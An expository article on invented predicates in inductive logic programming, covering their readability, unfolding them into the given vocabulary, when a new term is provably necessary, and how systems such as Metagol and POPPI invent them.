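# Invented predicates and the readability of learned rules

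## Learned rules and the terms they are written in

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns logical rules from examples. A person can, at least in principle, read these rules, unlike the large table of numbers that most machine learning produces, and ILP's practitioners count this among its main attractions. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues claim in *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021), a survey of the field, that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. Some ILP systems, however, add their own terms to the rules, called invented predicates, with names such as `inv1`, and a rule with an unknown word in it is harder to read. According to a footnote in *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), learned programs become less readable once they are large and contain a number of invented predicates.

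### What a rule learner receives and returns

A predicate is a symbol for a property or a relation. The number of its arguments is its arity: `happy` takes one argument, `mother` takes two. A predicate together with its arguments makes an atom, such as `mother(matilda,alice)`, which means that Matilda is the mother of Alice. Lower-case names stand for particular individuals and capital letters for variables. An atom about particular individuals, put forward as true, is a fact. A rule states that one atom holds whenever certain others do. Logic programmers write it with the conclusion first (the head), then the sign `:-`, which means "if", then the conditions (the body), with commas for "and":

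```
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,B).
```

In words, A is a grandparent of B if A is the mother of some C and C is the mother of B.

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describe the input of an ILP system as three sets. Background knowledge, B, holds the facts and rules that somebody supplies before learning starts. The positive examples, E⁺, are true cases of the target predicate, the one that the system has to define, and the negative examples, E⁻, are false cases of it. Suppose the target is `grandparent`, and the background knowledge is a corner of the family tree that Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, gave to the readers in their experiments:

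```
father(jake,alice).   mother(matilda,alice).
father(jake,john).    mother(matilda,john).
mother(alice,ted).    father(john,harry).
```

Jake and Matilda are each a grandparent of Ted and of Harry, which makes four positive examples. For negative examples, take `grandparent(jake,alice)` and `grandparent(ted,jake)`.

The output is a hypothesis H, a set of rules. In the standard setting it has to meet two conditions:

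```
B ∪ H ⊨ e   for every e in E⁺   (H is complete)
B ∪ H ⊭ e   for every e in E⁻   (H is consistent)
```

The sign ⊨ stands for entailment, which means that e is true in every situation where everything in B and H is true. The rule `grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,B)` breaks both conditions, since it makes Jake a grandparent of his own daughter and yields none of the four true cases. The mother-and-mother rule above is consistent but incomplete, because it accounts only for Matilda and Ted. Real examples contain mistakes, so most systems relax the conditions and look for the best score. Aleph, an older system that is still popular, by default scores a rule by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones.

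Without restrictions the supply of possible rules is infinite, and one natural restriction is vocabulary. A learner that cannot add terms builds its rules from the predicates in its examples and background knowledge, the given vocabulary. With only `mother` and `father` for the bodies, it needs four rules (the words after each `%` are a comment for the reader):

```
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,B).   % A is the mother of B's mother
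grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), father(C,B).   % A is the mother of B's father
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,B).   % A is the father of B's mother
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,B).   % A is the father of B's father
```

Each of the four positive examples depends on a different rule. Current systems still produce this version. *ANDRE* (2026), which describes a neural rule learner, reports exactly these four rules for the grandparent task, where the only atoms allowed in a rule body are `mother` and `father`. The rules are correct, if repetitive, and every word in them is familiar to English speakers. But they don't contain "parent", the word an English speaker would use to explain what a grandparent is.

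### The same relation with an invented predicate

A system that can add predicates may return this instead:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- inv1(A,C), inv1(C,B).
inv1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
inv1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

Cropper and Dumančić call this a classical example of predicate invention, the introduction of a predicate that occurs neither in the examples nor in the background knowledge. The invented predicate reduces the program from four rules to three and from twelve atoms to seven. The two programs give the same answer to every question about grandparents, but Cropper and Dumančić note that they are equivalent only in their consequences for `grandparent`, because their vocabularies differ. For example, only the shorter program implies `inv1(jake,alice)`.

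The shorter program is harder to read. To confirm from the four rules that Jake is a grandparent of Ted, a reader uses the rule with `father` and then `mother`, with Alice as the person in between. The shorter program requires some C such that `inv1(jake,C)` and `inv1(C,ted)` both hold, and a reader can't check this without first learning from the two lower rules that `inv1` covers mothers and fathers. Most readers will then think "parent" and recognize the first rule as the ordinary definition of a grandparent, but they supply that concept themselves, since the program only defines the label `inv1` as a disjunction of two known relations.

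The label is a placeholder. Metagol, a system that invents predicates, uses `inv1`. A variant of it adds a digit to the target's name, so the helper for `droplasts` is called `droplasts1`. Any unused name would work just as well logically. Replacing `inv1` throughout with `parent`, or with an unrelated word such as `teapot`, would not change any conclusion about grandparents. A good name therefore helps only the reader, and testing the rules against examples cannot reveal a bad one.

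This is not a serious obstacle in a three-line program, but it becomes one when invented predicates are defined using other invented predicates, because the reader must work out `inv1` to understand `inv2`. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *ADVENT* that such predicates get harder and harder to interpret, and that names like `inv_1` and `inv_2` make it difficult to tell which earlier inventions matter for a new task.

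### Private words and missing definitions

Muggleton and colleagues distinguish between public and private predicate symbols. A symbol is public with respect to a group of people if it is part of every member's background knowledge, and private otherwise. For English-speaking adults, `parent` is public and `inv1` is private. For them, understanding a private symbol means mapping it onto a public one that the reader already has, as when somebody looks at the two lower rules and thinks "parent".

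The definition is relative to a group, and a symbol is private for the whole group if even one member does not know it. This holds regardless of who introduced the symbol. In one version of their test materials, Muggleton and colleagues replaced `father` and `mother` with `q1` and `q2`, which made the given vocabulary private. Technical vocabulary has the same effect on outsiders. Cropper and Dumančić reproduce a rule from drug design that ranks one compound above another by the polarisability, hydrogen donors and flexibility of the chemical group at a certain position. A medicinal chemist can read this rule immediately, but most other people cannot, even though it contains no invented predicates.

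How well a reader can understand a private symbol depends on what comes with it. In the grandparent program, `inv1` has its own rules, which lead back to `mother` and `father`, so it is a defined invented predicate. Given the definition and the six facts, anyone can compute its extension (the set of pairs of which it is true), which here consists of the six parent-child pairs. Rules can also lead back indirectly. Cropper and Dumančić show Metagol learning what an even number is with the help of an invented predicate, `even_1`. In the learned program, zero is even, a number is even if it comes directly after an `even_1` number, and a number is `even_1` if it comes directly after an even one. The definitions of `even` and `even_1` refer to each other, but each step moves down one number and the process stops at zero, so `even_1` has a definite extension, the odd numbers.

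A hidden predicate has no rules of its own. It occurs in the bodies of other rules, or the system assigns it a list of instances, and a reader has nothing else to go on. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, describe a case from work by Sato and colleagues on a database of films and people. From two known relations, the language of an item and its genre, the method computes a third, `r2_abd`, that links the other two:

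```
language(X,Z) ⇔ genre(X,Y) ∧ r2_abd(Y,Z)
```

For `r2_abd`, the method produces a matrix that in effect lists which genres go with which languages. Gentili and colleagues suggest that the relation could be called `genre_lang`, but the user has to supply both the name and the interpretation. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) describes a more recent system that learns from pictures of coloured shapes. For one class of picture, its rules specify only that a picture is positive if `p1` or `p2` holds of two things in it. To find out what `p1` was, the researchers drew a random sample of 20 objects and had language models describe the relation, which produced the description "same shape (triangle) with different colors".

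Usage varies in the literature. *Theory reconstruction* (2016) uses "hidden predicates" for symbols that each have exactly one definition, and Gentili and colleagues use the term similarly when describing probabilistic rules. Muggleton and colleagues count a symbol as an invention only if the learned program defines it, so `r2_abd` would not strictly be an invention under their definition. In the following sections, "invented predicate" means any symbol that the learner adds, and "hidden predicate" means an invented predicate without a definition.

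### What "uninterpretable" can mean

People who call a learned rule uninterpretable because of a symbol like `inv1` may have any of several complaints in mind.

The mildest complaint is that the invented symbol has no name. In the grandparent program, every reader knows the concept and can see its definition, so supplying the word "parent" resolves the complaint.

It may also be that the concept has no familiar counterpart. Suppose a system had returned these rules for `inv1`:

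```
inv1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
inv1(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,B).
```

Now `inv1` is true of A and B if A is the mother of B or the father of B's mother. This definition is as exact as the one for parent, and anybody can check whether it applies to a given pair, but English has no word for it. The name `mother_or_mothers_father` repeats the definition without connecting it to a concept the reader already has. In the terms of Muggleton and colleagues, there is no public predicate for this private one to map onto, so a reader who wants to use it has to learn a new concept.

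Milder versions are probably common. Gentili and colleagues discuss a rule for predicting which professor advises which student. The rule uses an invented predicate, `r_1_1`, that links two people and a project if the two have a joint publication from that project. They propose calling the predicate "collaborated on". This is the nearest ordinary phrase, but it is broader than the definition, since people collaborate on many projects without publishing together.

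The most serious complaint is that nothing fixes what the symbol refers to. If the learner keeps the rule `grandparent(A,B) :- inv1(A,C), inv1(C,B)` but loses the definition of `inv1` and the facts about mothers and fathers, it still has the examples in which Jake and Matilda are grandparents of Ted and Harry. It must find pairs for `inv1` that produce those four cases and no others. The real parent pairs do this, with Alice linking the grandparents to Ted and John linking them to Harry. Using Alice as the link every time works equally well, so that `inv1` holds of Jake and Alice, Matilda and Alice, Alice and Ted, and Alice and Harry. These pairs produce all four positive examples and neither negative example. But `inv1` cannot mean "parent" on this reading, because Alice is Harry's aunt.

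A preference for simplicity does not select the intended reading either. Listing the real parents takes six pairs and listing the false ones takes four, so a learner that minimised the number of pairs would choose the false family. The same ambiguity occurs in a real system, the Apperception Engine, which looks for a theory that makes sense of a sequence of observations. In a worked example, *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) gives one interpretation in which three invented predicates, `p1` to `p3`, stand for the three states of a hidden machine, and another of the same sequence that replaces those predicates with an invented object. There are always infinitely many such interpretations. Some score better than others on the engine's measure, which gives it a reason to choose one, but a good score is not evidence that `p1` refers to anything in particular.

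Developmental psychologists see the same difficulty in how children learn. Bonawitz, Ullman and colleagues (2019), who studied how four- and five-year-olds learn about magnets, call it a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the child needs the concepts to state the laws, but the concepts get their meaning only from their role in the laws.

Anyone who has to check, correct or reuse a learned rule needs to know why an invented predicate in it is hard to read, because the remedies differ. If the predicate only lacks a name, it can be given one. If the concept is unfamiliar, the reader can study its definition and practise on cases. If nothing fixes what the predicate refers to, the rule can't yet be checked against anything, and a name like "parent" would only hide the gap until somebody applied the rule to a new family.

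## Deciding whether a new term is needed

A reader who can't make sense of `inv1` can often remove it by replacing each occurrence with its definition, which is called unfolding. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much longer the rules become. If unfolding fails, a different set of rules might still define the target in the given vocabulary. The term is necessary only if no such set exists. Showing that is much harder, so it makes sense to try unfolding first.

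### Unfolding a definition

Unfolding deals with one occurrence at a time. Here is the grandparent program again, with new letters for the variables in the definition, since a variable's name has no meaning outside its own rule:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- inv1(A,C), inv1(C,B).
inv1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
inv1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
```

Start with the condition `inv1(A,C)`. It matches the head `inv1(X,Y)` if X is A and Y is C, which turns the two bodies of the definition into `mother(A,C)` and `father(A,C)`. Each of them replaces the condition in its own copy of the rule:

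```
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), inv1(C,B).
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), inv1(C,B).
```

Each rule still contains one `inv1`. Replacing `inv1(C,B)` with each of its two definitions, with C for X and B for Y, splits both rules in two again. The result is the four mother-and-father rules that a learner without invented predicates returns. No other rule now uses `inv1`, so the two rules that define it can be deleted.

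Renaming variables matters when a definition has variables of its own. One of the rules for "mother, or mother's father" was `inv1(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,B)`. If someone replaced `inv1(A,C)` in the grandparent rule with this rule's body but didn't rename the body's own C, the two Cs would become the same variable, and the result would include `mother(C,C)`, a woman who is her own mother. Renaming the body's C to D gives the correct conditions, `father(A,D), mother(D,C)`.

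Unfolding is also a good way to find out what a program really defines. For their experiments on family relations, Muggleton and colleagues wrote several programs with and without an invented predicate `p1`, which stands for "parent". The rule that they print for "grandfather" is

```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

When `p1` is unfolded, the program covers both parents of Y's father, so it wrongly includes a grandmother and omits the mother's father. The version without `p1`, printed beside it, defines "grandfather" correctly, so the two are not equivalent. The intended rule was presumably `p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), p1(Z,Y)`. The error is easy to miss until `p1` is unfolded.

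Definitions that refer to each other, like those of `even` and `even_1`, look like an obstacle, but they need not be one. If `succ(A,B)` means that B comes directly after A, the two rules are:

```
even(B) :- succ(A,B), even_1(A).
even_1(B) :- succ(A,B), even(A).
```

Substituting the second into the first gives `even(B) :- succ(A,B), succ(C,A), even(C)`, which means that a number is even if it is two more than an even number. The program is still recursive (it defines a predicate using that same predicate), but the predicate that calls itself is now the target, which the reader has to keep anyway. Unfolding cannot remove an invented predicate that calls itself, because every substitution brings it back. It also cannot remove a hidden predicate, which has no definition to substitute.

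### What the substitution costs

Muggleton and colleagues measure the length of a program by counting the occurrences of predicate symbols, function symbols and variables. The atom `mother(A,C)` counts as three, and a grandparent rule with a head and two conditions as nine. By this count their four family relations, with the grandfather rule corrected, come out as follows:

| Target | Without "parent" | With "parent" |
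|---|---|---|
| grandfather | 18 | 21 |
| ancestor | 30 | 27 |
| grandparent | 36 | 21 |
| great-grandparent | 96 | 24 |

Defining "parent" takes twelve symbols, whatever the target. A grandfather is the father of a mother or of a father, so only one of the two steps can be either parent, and the invented predicate saves one rule of nine symbols. The program therefore ends up three symbols longer. For a great-grandparent, all three steps can be either a mother or a father, so without "parent" the learner has to write a separate rule for each of the eight combinations.

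In general, a relation that spans n generations takes 2ⁿ rules without the term, each with a head and n conditions:

```
without "parent":  3(n+1) · 2ⁿ
with "parent":     3(n+1) + 12
```

For five generations that is 576 symbols against 30, and for ten it is 33,792 against 45. The growth comes from the number of alternatives in the definition. If an invented predicate has k rules and occurs m times in the body of a rule, unfolding it turns that rule into kᵐ rules. With a single defining rule, k is 1, so unfolding still produces only one rule.

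Inventing `parent` shortens the definition of `ancestor` by only three symbols out of thirty, because recursion already covers any number of generations. Four rules define `ancestor` using only `father` and `mother`: a father is an ancestor, a mother is an ancestor, the father of an ancestor is an ancestor, and the mother of an ancestor is an ancestor. Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2015) write that a system with only `father` and `mother` facts must invent `parent` in order to learn `ancestor`. If "must" means that no program exists without the new term, the claim is too strong.

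Counting one target at a time can undervalue a term, though. A single rule set that defines all four relations in the table takes 180 symbols without "parent" and 57 with it, because the twelve-symbol definition appears only once. Once the definition is shared, even "grandfather" takes fewer symbols to state with the term than without it.

Some invented predicates make a program longer and give nothing back. They arise because many learners accept only rules of a certain shape. Stahl, in *On the Utility of Predicate Invention in Inductive Logic Programming*, describes a learner whose only template has two conditions, while the target rule has three, `p(X) :- q(X), r(X), s(X)`. The learner can still express the target if it splits the rule:

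```
p(X) :- q(X), newp(X).
newp(X) :- r(X), s(X).
```

This version has twelve symbols, compared with eight in the original. `newp` exists because the template was too short, so a reader has no reason to look for a concept behind it. The reader should unfold it before trying to interpret it.

A reader can also keep some invented predicates and remove others. Suppose a learner defines a relation across eight generations by repeated doubling: `inv1` is "parent", `inv2` is two `inv1` steps, `inv3` is two `inv2` steps, and the target is two `inv3` steps. The program has 39 symbols. Unfolding `inv2` and `inv3` leaves the definition of `inv1` and one rule with eight `inv1` steps. This version also has 39 symbols, but one unfamiliar term instead of three. Unfolding `inv1` as well would increase the total to 6,912 symbols.

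### A target that cannot do without the term

The four family relations all have a correct definition in terms of mothers and fathers. Some targets have no finite definition in the given vocabulary, and a question about routes through a network provides an example. Let `edge(X,Y)` mean that a directed graph has an arrow from X to Y, and let two of its nodes be called a and b. The target `t(X)` should hold if someone who follows the arrows can get from X to a and can also get from X to b. With an invented predicate, three rules are enough:

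```
t(X) :- reach(X,a), reach(X,b).
reach(X,Y) :- edge(X,Y).
reach(X,Y) :- edge(X,Z), reach(Z,Y).
```

The definition of `reach` calls itself, so unfolding never finishes. Substituting for `reach(X,a)` produces one rule with `edge(X,a)` and another with `edge(X,Z), reach(Z,a)`, and the second still contains the term. This alone doesn't make `reach` necessary. If the target were only "X can reach a", it could do the recursion itself:

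```
t(X) :- edge(X,a).
t(X) :- edge(X,Z), t(Z).
```

With two destinations, the second rule still holds, since a node with an arrow to a node that satisfies `t` also satisfies `t`. But the recursion may have to start at a node where the paths to `a` and `b` divide, beyond which no single node reaches both. These paths can be of any length, and a rule with a finite number of conditions cannot describe them all.

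To prove this, suppose that a finite set of rules for `t` is correct on every graph. The rules may use `edge`, `t` and the names a and b, but they contain no negation or function symbols and define no predicate other than `t`. Let m be the largest number of conditions in any one rule. Now take a graph consisting of a node s and two separate paths from it, one to a and one to b, each with m+1 arrows. Only s satisfies `t`, because every other node leads to at most one of a and b.

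The rules have to derive `t(s)`. The first rule to derive it can't have a condition that uses `t`, since the only true case is `t(s)` itself, which nothing has derived yet. So all its conditions concern arrows, and there are at most m conditions, too few to cover the m+1 arrows on the path from s to a. If we delete an arrow on that path that the rule doesn't use, the rule still derives `t(s)`, but s no longer reaches a. The rules are therefore wrong on the new graph. By the same argument, any other finite set of rules also fails.

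A fixed set of rules can replace `reach` only if the graphs are limited in size. On a graph with at most N nodes, no shortest route needs more than N arrows, so N² rules are enough, one for each pair of route lengths. For ten nodes that means 100 rules, the longest with 20 conditions. These rules are correct on graphs of up to ten nodes but miss some cases on larger ones.

Necessity also depends on how somebody has stated the target. Give `t` three arguments, so that `t(X,Y,Z)` means that X can reach both Y and Z, and the invented predicate becomes superfluous:

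```
t(X,Y,Y) :- edge(X,Y).
t(X,Y,Y) :- edge(X,W), t(W,Y,Y).
t(X,Y,Z) :- t(X,Y,Y), t(X,Z,Z).
```

Here `t(X,Y,Y)` replaces `reach(X,Y)`. The vocabulary is one word smaller, but removing the term hardly makes the program more readable, because the reader still needs the concept of reachability to follow it and now has to recognize that concept from a repeated argument.

Stahl takes an older example from Charles Ling's 1991 report on necessary theoretical terms. A learner receives facts about multiplying natural numbers and may use only `multiply`, the number 0 and the function that adds one. According to Stahl, no solution exists in this vocabulary, and the learner succeeds only with a new predicate for addition. The usual definition of multiplication uses addition: (x+1) times y is x times y, plus y. Addition has its own recursive definition, in which (x+1) plus y is one more than x plus y.

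`reach` and `add` are both recursive, and Stahl explains why they must be. In ordinary rules without negation, a necessary new predicate has to be recursive, because otherwise we could unfold it and use only the original vocabulary. A reader can therefore quickly classify a non-recursive term such as "parent" as at most useful, however much space it saves. Recursion doesn't prove that a new term is necessary, though, since `ancestor` is recursive and a learner can define it as a target without inventing any predicates.

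Negation changes this. Cerna and Cropper, in *Generalisation through Negation and Predicate Invention*, combine the two features so that a learner can express conditions about all objects of some kind. Suppose the target is a node whose arrows all lead to red nodes:

```
safe(X) :- node(X), not inv1(X).
inv1(X) :- edge(X,Y), not red(Y).
```

`not` means that the program cannot derive the atom after it. So `inv1` holds of a node with at least one arrow to a node that isn't red, and a node is safe if `inv1` doesn't hold of it. The rules aren't recursive, but `inv1` still can't be unfolded, because `not` applies to a single atom and the definition of `inv1` has two conditions and a variable of its own.

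No other set of rules avoids the problem either, provided that `safe` is the only predicate they define and they don't negate it. Suppose such rules correctly derive that X is safe. If we add a new node that isn't red, with an arrow to it from X, the facts about the old nodes don't change. The rules therefore still derive that X is safe, which is now false. Outside the rule language, though, a reader can easily do without this term. "Every arrow from X leads to a red node" says the same thing in plain English, and standard logical notation expresses it just as directly with "for all".

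### What logic settles in general

Proofs like the one for `t` deal with a single target. The general theorems concern the ideal case, in which the learner has every true fact about the target rather than a sample. The main positive result in Stahl, *Predicate Invention in ILP*, an overview of early systems, is a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1952. Given additional predicates, a finite set of axioms can generate any set of first-order formulas that a computer program could list one after another, even if the list never ends. New predicates can therefore always make up for missing vocabulary, at least in unrestricted first-order logic.

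The theorem is of limited help to someone who wants fewer terms. Kleene's proof constructs the axioms, but Stahl points out that it adds new predicates whether or not they are needed and is not a practical method for finding a good set. The theorem also doesn't carry over to learners with a restricted rule language, because the new predicates are subject to the same restrictions as the old ones.

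However, the logician William Craig proved that if a program can list the axioms of a theory, it is possible to remove any chosen predicates and keep every consequence that doesn't mention them. The new list of axioms may be infinite. For `t`, the list has one rule for a path of one arrow to a and one arrow to b, another for a path of one arrow to a and two arrows to b, and so on through all pairs of lengths. These rules use only the given vocabulary, and together they are correct on every graph. In this sense no term is indispensable, although a person can't read an infinite list of rules.

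A finite set of positive examples is itself a correct hypothesis, as Stahl notes, and it needs no invented predicate. A reader who cares only about the recorded cases can therefore replace any program with a table of its answers. New terms become necessary only when a finite set of rules must also be correct for cases that nobody has listed.

That distinction reconciles the proof about `t` with a theorem in Stahl's paper on the utility of predicate invention. Stahl proves that adding new predicates never makes a failed learning task solvable if the rules contain no function symbols. The rules for `t` contain none, yet `t` needs `reach`. Her theorem, however, assumes a fixed, finite set of named individuals. Only rules with a limited number of different variables then matter, so there are finitely many rules to consider, and a reader can unfold even a recursive definition into a finite list,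 such as the N² rules for graphs of limited size. The proof about `t` requires one program for graphs of every size, and Stahl accepts that new predicates may be necessary in that case.

The example she gives for that point doesn't support it, however. The target is `male_ancestor`, the given vocabulary is `parent` and `male`, and Stahl suggests that a program for arbitrarily many people might need a new predicate such as `ancestor`. But the target can do the recursion if it starts from the other end:

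```
male_ancestor(X,Y) :- male(X), parent(X,Y).
male_ancestor(X,Y) :- male_ancestor(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
```

The second rule keeps the same man X and moves down one generation at a time, through women as well as men. The reachability example is a sound replacement. The mistake is still instructive, because an expert who has tried only one way of arranging the recursion can wrongly conclude that a term is necessary.

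Invention also does not help when rules may not contain function symbols or any variable that is missing from the head. Under this restriction, "grandparent" has no general definition in terms of `parent`, because the rule has no variable for the person in between. Stahl proves that no invented predicate can make up for this. The learner needs to be allowed another variable, so a reader who sees it invent terms under such a restriction has reason to question the restriction before the vocabulary.

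Under other restrictions a new predicate can change what the rules predict. In another of Stahl's examples, the target holds of X if an `s` link leads from X to something that is `r`, either directly or after one or two `q` links. Three rules express this. A learner that may not write such long rules can use a recursive predicate:

```
p(X) :- s(X,U), newp(U).
newp(U) :- r(U).
newp(U) :- q(U,V), newp(V).
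```

These rules also accept chains of three or more `q` links. Stahl counts the ability to express such recursion as an advantage of invention over allowing longer rules, and it is one if the longer chains belong to the target. A reader who replaces `newp` with the three original rules is making a narrower claim about new cases, and should check which claim the data support.

No general procedure can decide whether a vocabulary is sufficient. Stahl derives this from Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for telling, from a program's text, whether the set it lists has a given non-trivial property. Here the set contains the true facts about the target, and the property is having a finite set of axioms in the given language. Individual cases can still have proofs, as `t` does. But if a search for rules without the invented predicate finds none, it may have stopped too early. A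 learner with a finite, checkable space of possible rule sets can try them all. If none works, the vocabulary is insufficient for rules of that form, though a slightly longer rule might still work.

Systems that invent predicates therefore rely on heuristics, and the choice of heuristic affects what a reader can conclude from a new term. CIGOL, an early system, introduces a term when doing so makes the whole set of rules smaller, so its terms may be only useful abbreviations. Ling's system MENDEL treats growth of the rules beyond a fixed bound as a sign that a term is missing. It then accepts a new predicate only if the definition is directly recursive, which would exclude "parent" and could admit `reach`. MOBAL invents a predicate when no existing one separates the exceptions to a rule from the cases where the rule works. ADVENT, a recent system, checks automatically for a missing term.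 A predicate invented by any of these systems has only passed a heuristic test, so the reader still has to try unfolding it to learn whether the rules can do without it.

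## Inventing terms that come with a definition

A learner that adds a predicate must decide how many arguments it takes, their order, and the type of each. These choices affect people reading the rules as well as the learner. Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, cite them as a reason predicate invention is hard, and note that most ILP systems do not attempt it.

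### The choices behind a new term

In the grandparent program `inv1` needs two arguments. With only one it could mean "is a parent", but the rules would no longer record whose parent. The order of the two arguments is arbitrary, though. This program also has three rules and seven atoms, and it gives the same answers about grandparents:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- inv1(C,A), inv1(B,C).
inv1(A,B) :- mother(B,A).
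inv1(A,B) :- father(B,A).
```

Now `inv1(X,Y)` means that X is a child of Y. A learner that scores programs only by their length and their fit to the examples would score both versions the same. Most readers will probably find this version harder, because the chain runs backwards from grandchild to grandparent. Anyone who names the term also has to check the argument order, since calling this `inv1` "parent" would reverse every pair.

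The type of an argument is the kind of thing that can fill it, such as a person, a list or a project. Knowing the types narrows down what a predicate can mean. Some systems require the user to declare the number and types of each new predicate's arguments in advance, which, as Cropper and Morel remark, "rather defeats the point". Others try every possible combination, which is slow, or infer the types from how the rules use the predicate.

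Systems usually cap the number of new terms because each one is another definition to learn, but a learner with too few may need longer rules or more of them. Systems also differ in when they invent predicates. Some do it while searching for a definition of the target, so the reader can at least see what the term is for. Others do it beforehand, from the background knowledge alone, or afterwards, from finished rules.

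A learner that solves many tasks must also decide which terms to keep. *Turning 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton, 2020) describes a system that saves each solution, along with its invented parts, and reuses them in harder tasks, forming a hierarchy in which each program builds on simpler ones. Too many irrelevant predicates make learning worse, so a later system, Forgetgol, also deletes some of what it has learned. Readers also have reason to want fewer terms, because a rule at the top of such a hierarchy may depend on definitions that the learner wrote for a quite different task.

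### Inverse resolution

Unfolding replaces a condition with its definition. In 1988 Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine proposed running this kind of step in reverse. Their method compares rules that are partly the same, keeps the common part, and puts a new predicate in place of the part that differs. Two of the four grandparent rules begin with `mother(A,C)`:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,B).   % C is B's mother
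grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), father(C,B).   % C is B's father
```

They differ only in the last condition, so the method replaces them with:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), inv1(C,B).
inv1(C,B) :- mother(C,B).
inv1(C,B) :- father(C,B).
```

This also determines the invented predicate's arity. The conditions that differ share the variables C and B with the rest of the rule, so C and B become the predicate's arguments.

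The two rules that begin with `father(A,C)` give another new predicate, `inv2`, with the same definition as `inv1`. If the learner detects this and merges the two, the remaining grandparent rules differ only in their first condition. Comparing those rules produces "mother or father" a third time, and another merger leaves the familiar three-rule program. If the learner misses the first duplicate, the reader gets two names for "parent" and no sign that they mean the same thing.

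The length of the program does not fall steadily either. The four original rules have 36 symbols, counted the same way as for the family relations. The first invention raises this to 39, the second lowers it to 30 if the learner merges the duplicates, and the third lowers it to 21. A learner that accepted only steps that shorten the program would therefore reject the first invention and never reach the other two.

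According to *Theory reconstruction*, methods that build terms from the similarities or differences between formulas tend to produce too many predicates, many of them useless. Cropper and Morel add that nobody had shown the early methods to be complete, meaning certain to find a solution whenever one exists, partly because the methods did not clearly limit which programs to consider.

The reader of such a program gets an unnamed list of alternatives. Some systems ask an expert for a name, such as "parent", during learning. Otherwise, someone has to add the name afterwards, and researchers now also use language models for this.

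### Metagol's templates

Metagol restricts the search with metarules, which are rule templates whose predicates are left blank. Two of them are enough for the grandparent program:

```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).     % chain
P(A,B) :- Q(A,B).             % identity
```

P, Q and R stand for predicates that Metagol has to fill in. If it uses the chain template with `grandparent` for P and only `mother` and `father` for Q and R, it needs four rules. If the limit is three, Metagol can use `inv1` for both Q and R, and use the identity template twice to define `inv1` as `mother` or `father`. The template fixes the arity and the order of the arguments, so the learner has much less to search through.

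A template can also force an invention because it is too short, as in Stahl's `newp` example. Cropper and colleagues show a program that removes the first four elements of a list, where `tail(A,B)` means that B is the list A without its first element:

```
f(A,B) :- inv1(A,C), inv1(C,B).
inv1(A,B) :- tail(A,C), tail(C,B).
```

`inv1` removes two elements. A single rule with four `tail` conditions would be shorter, at five atoms instead of six, but the chain template allows only two conditions per rule. Cropper and colleagues see this limit as an advantage because it makes Metagol break a problem into reusable parts.

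The user has to supply the templates, and a bad choice can make a task unsolvable. Cropper and Morel tested Metagol on ten small list-processing tasks, such as finding the last element or checking whether a list is sorted, with ten positive and ten negative examples of each. Half the test cases were negative, so a program that accepts nothing scores 50%. Metagol scored 50% on seven tasks and at least 99% on the other three. Its search method may partly explain the low scores, but when Cropper and Morel gave the same templates to their own, more successful system, its score fell to 50% on eight of the ten tasks.

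### Learning from failed programs

That system, POPPI, extends Popper, which generates a complete program, tests it on the examples, and uses each failure to exclude other programs that must fail for the same reason. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020) introduced Popper and lists predicate invention among the features Popper does not yet support.

Suppose Popper tries `grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,B)`, which wrongly covers Jake and Alice. Adding rules cannot remove a wrong answer, so Popper excludes every program that adds rules to this one. Suppose it then tries the mother-and-mother rule, which covers only Matilda and Ted. Adding conditions cannot make a rule cover more cases, so Popper excludes every stricter version, but it may still add other rules to the program. Popper tries programs in order of size, measured in atoms, so the first one that passes the test is as short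 as possible.

POPPI lets Popper use new predicates in both heads and bodies. It can then test a program in which a grandparent rule has two `inv1` conditions and `inv1` has a single definition, `mother`. This program also covers only Matilda and Ted. Its failure excludes stricter versions of the program, but not versions with a second definition of `inv1`. Adding `father` as that definition gives the seven-atom solution.

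In POPPI, the user sets limits on the number of rules, conditions and variables, but does not have to provide templates or describe the new predicates. If a program may have n rules, POPPI considers up to n−1 new predicates, tries different arities and infers the types. Every invented predicate must occur in at least one head and one body, so there are no unused definitions. The definition of an invented predicate cannot use the target, and `inv2` cannot use `inv1`, so a reader can start with the highest number and work back to the target. This ordering also means that POPPI cannot express a pair like `even` and `even_1`, whose definitions refer to each other.

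Cropper and Morel first compared POPPI and Popper on tasks designed to benefit from invention, such as moving a robot a fixed number of steps to the right. POPPI learned these much faster than Popper, which needs one long rule for them. On the ten list-processing tasks, which should not need new terms, the two systems' accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point. POPPI usually took longer, for example 91 seconds instead of 48 to learn to find a duplicate. Cropper and Morel write that it always took less than twice as long, but their table gives 0.7 seconds against 0.2 for testing whether an element belongs to a list.

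*Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) combined invention with the fitting of numbers. A learner called PyGol had to work out which nodes of a network are active. In one pattern, a node is active if some node two steps away has a score above a threshold. PyGol invented `reach2` to represent being two steps away, and a separate solver, Z3, chose the threshold. The learner failed on all but the simplest task without invention, and its accuracy was poor when it had invention but no solver.

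The rule that the paper prints for this pattern contains only two `edge` conditions and a condition on the score, although the paper concludes that such patterns cannot be represented without an auxiliary predicate. `reach2` is not recursive, so a reader can replace it with its definition. PyGol needed the predicate only because of the kind of rule it could build.

### Invention with negation

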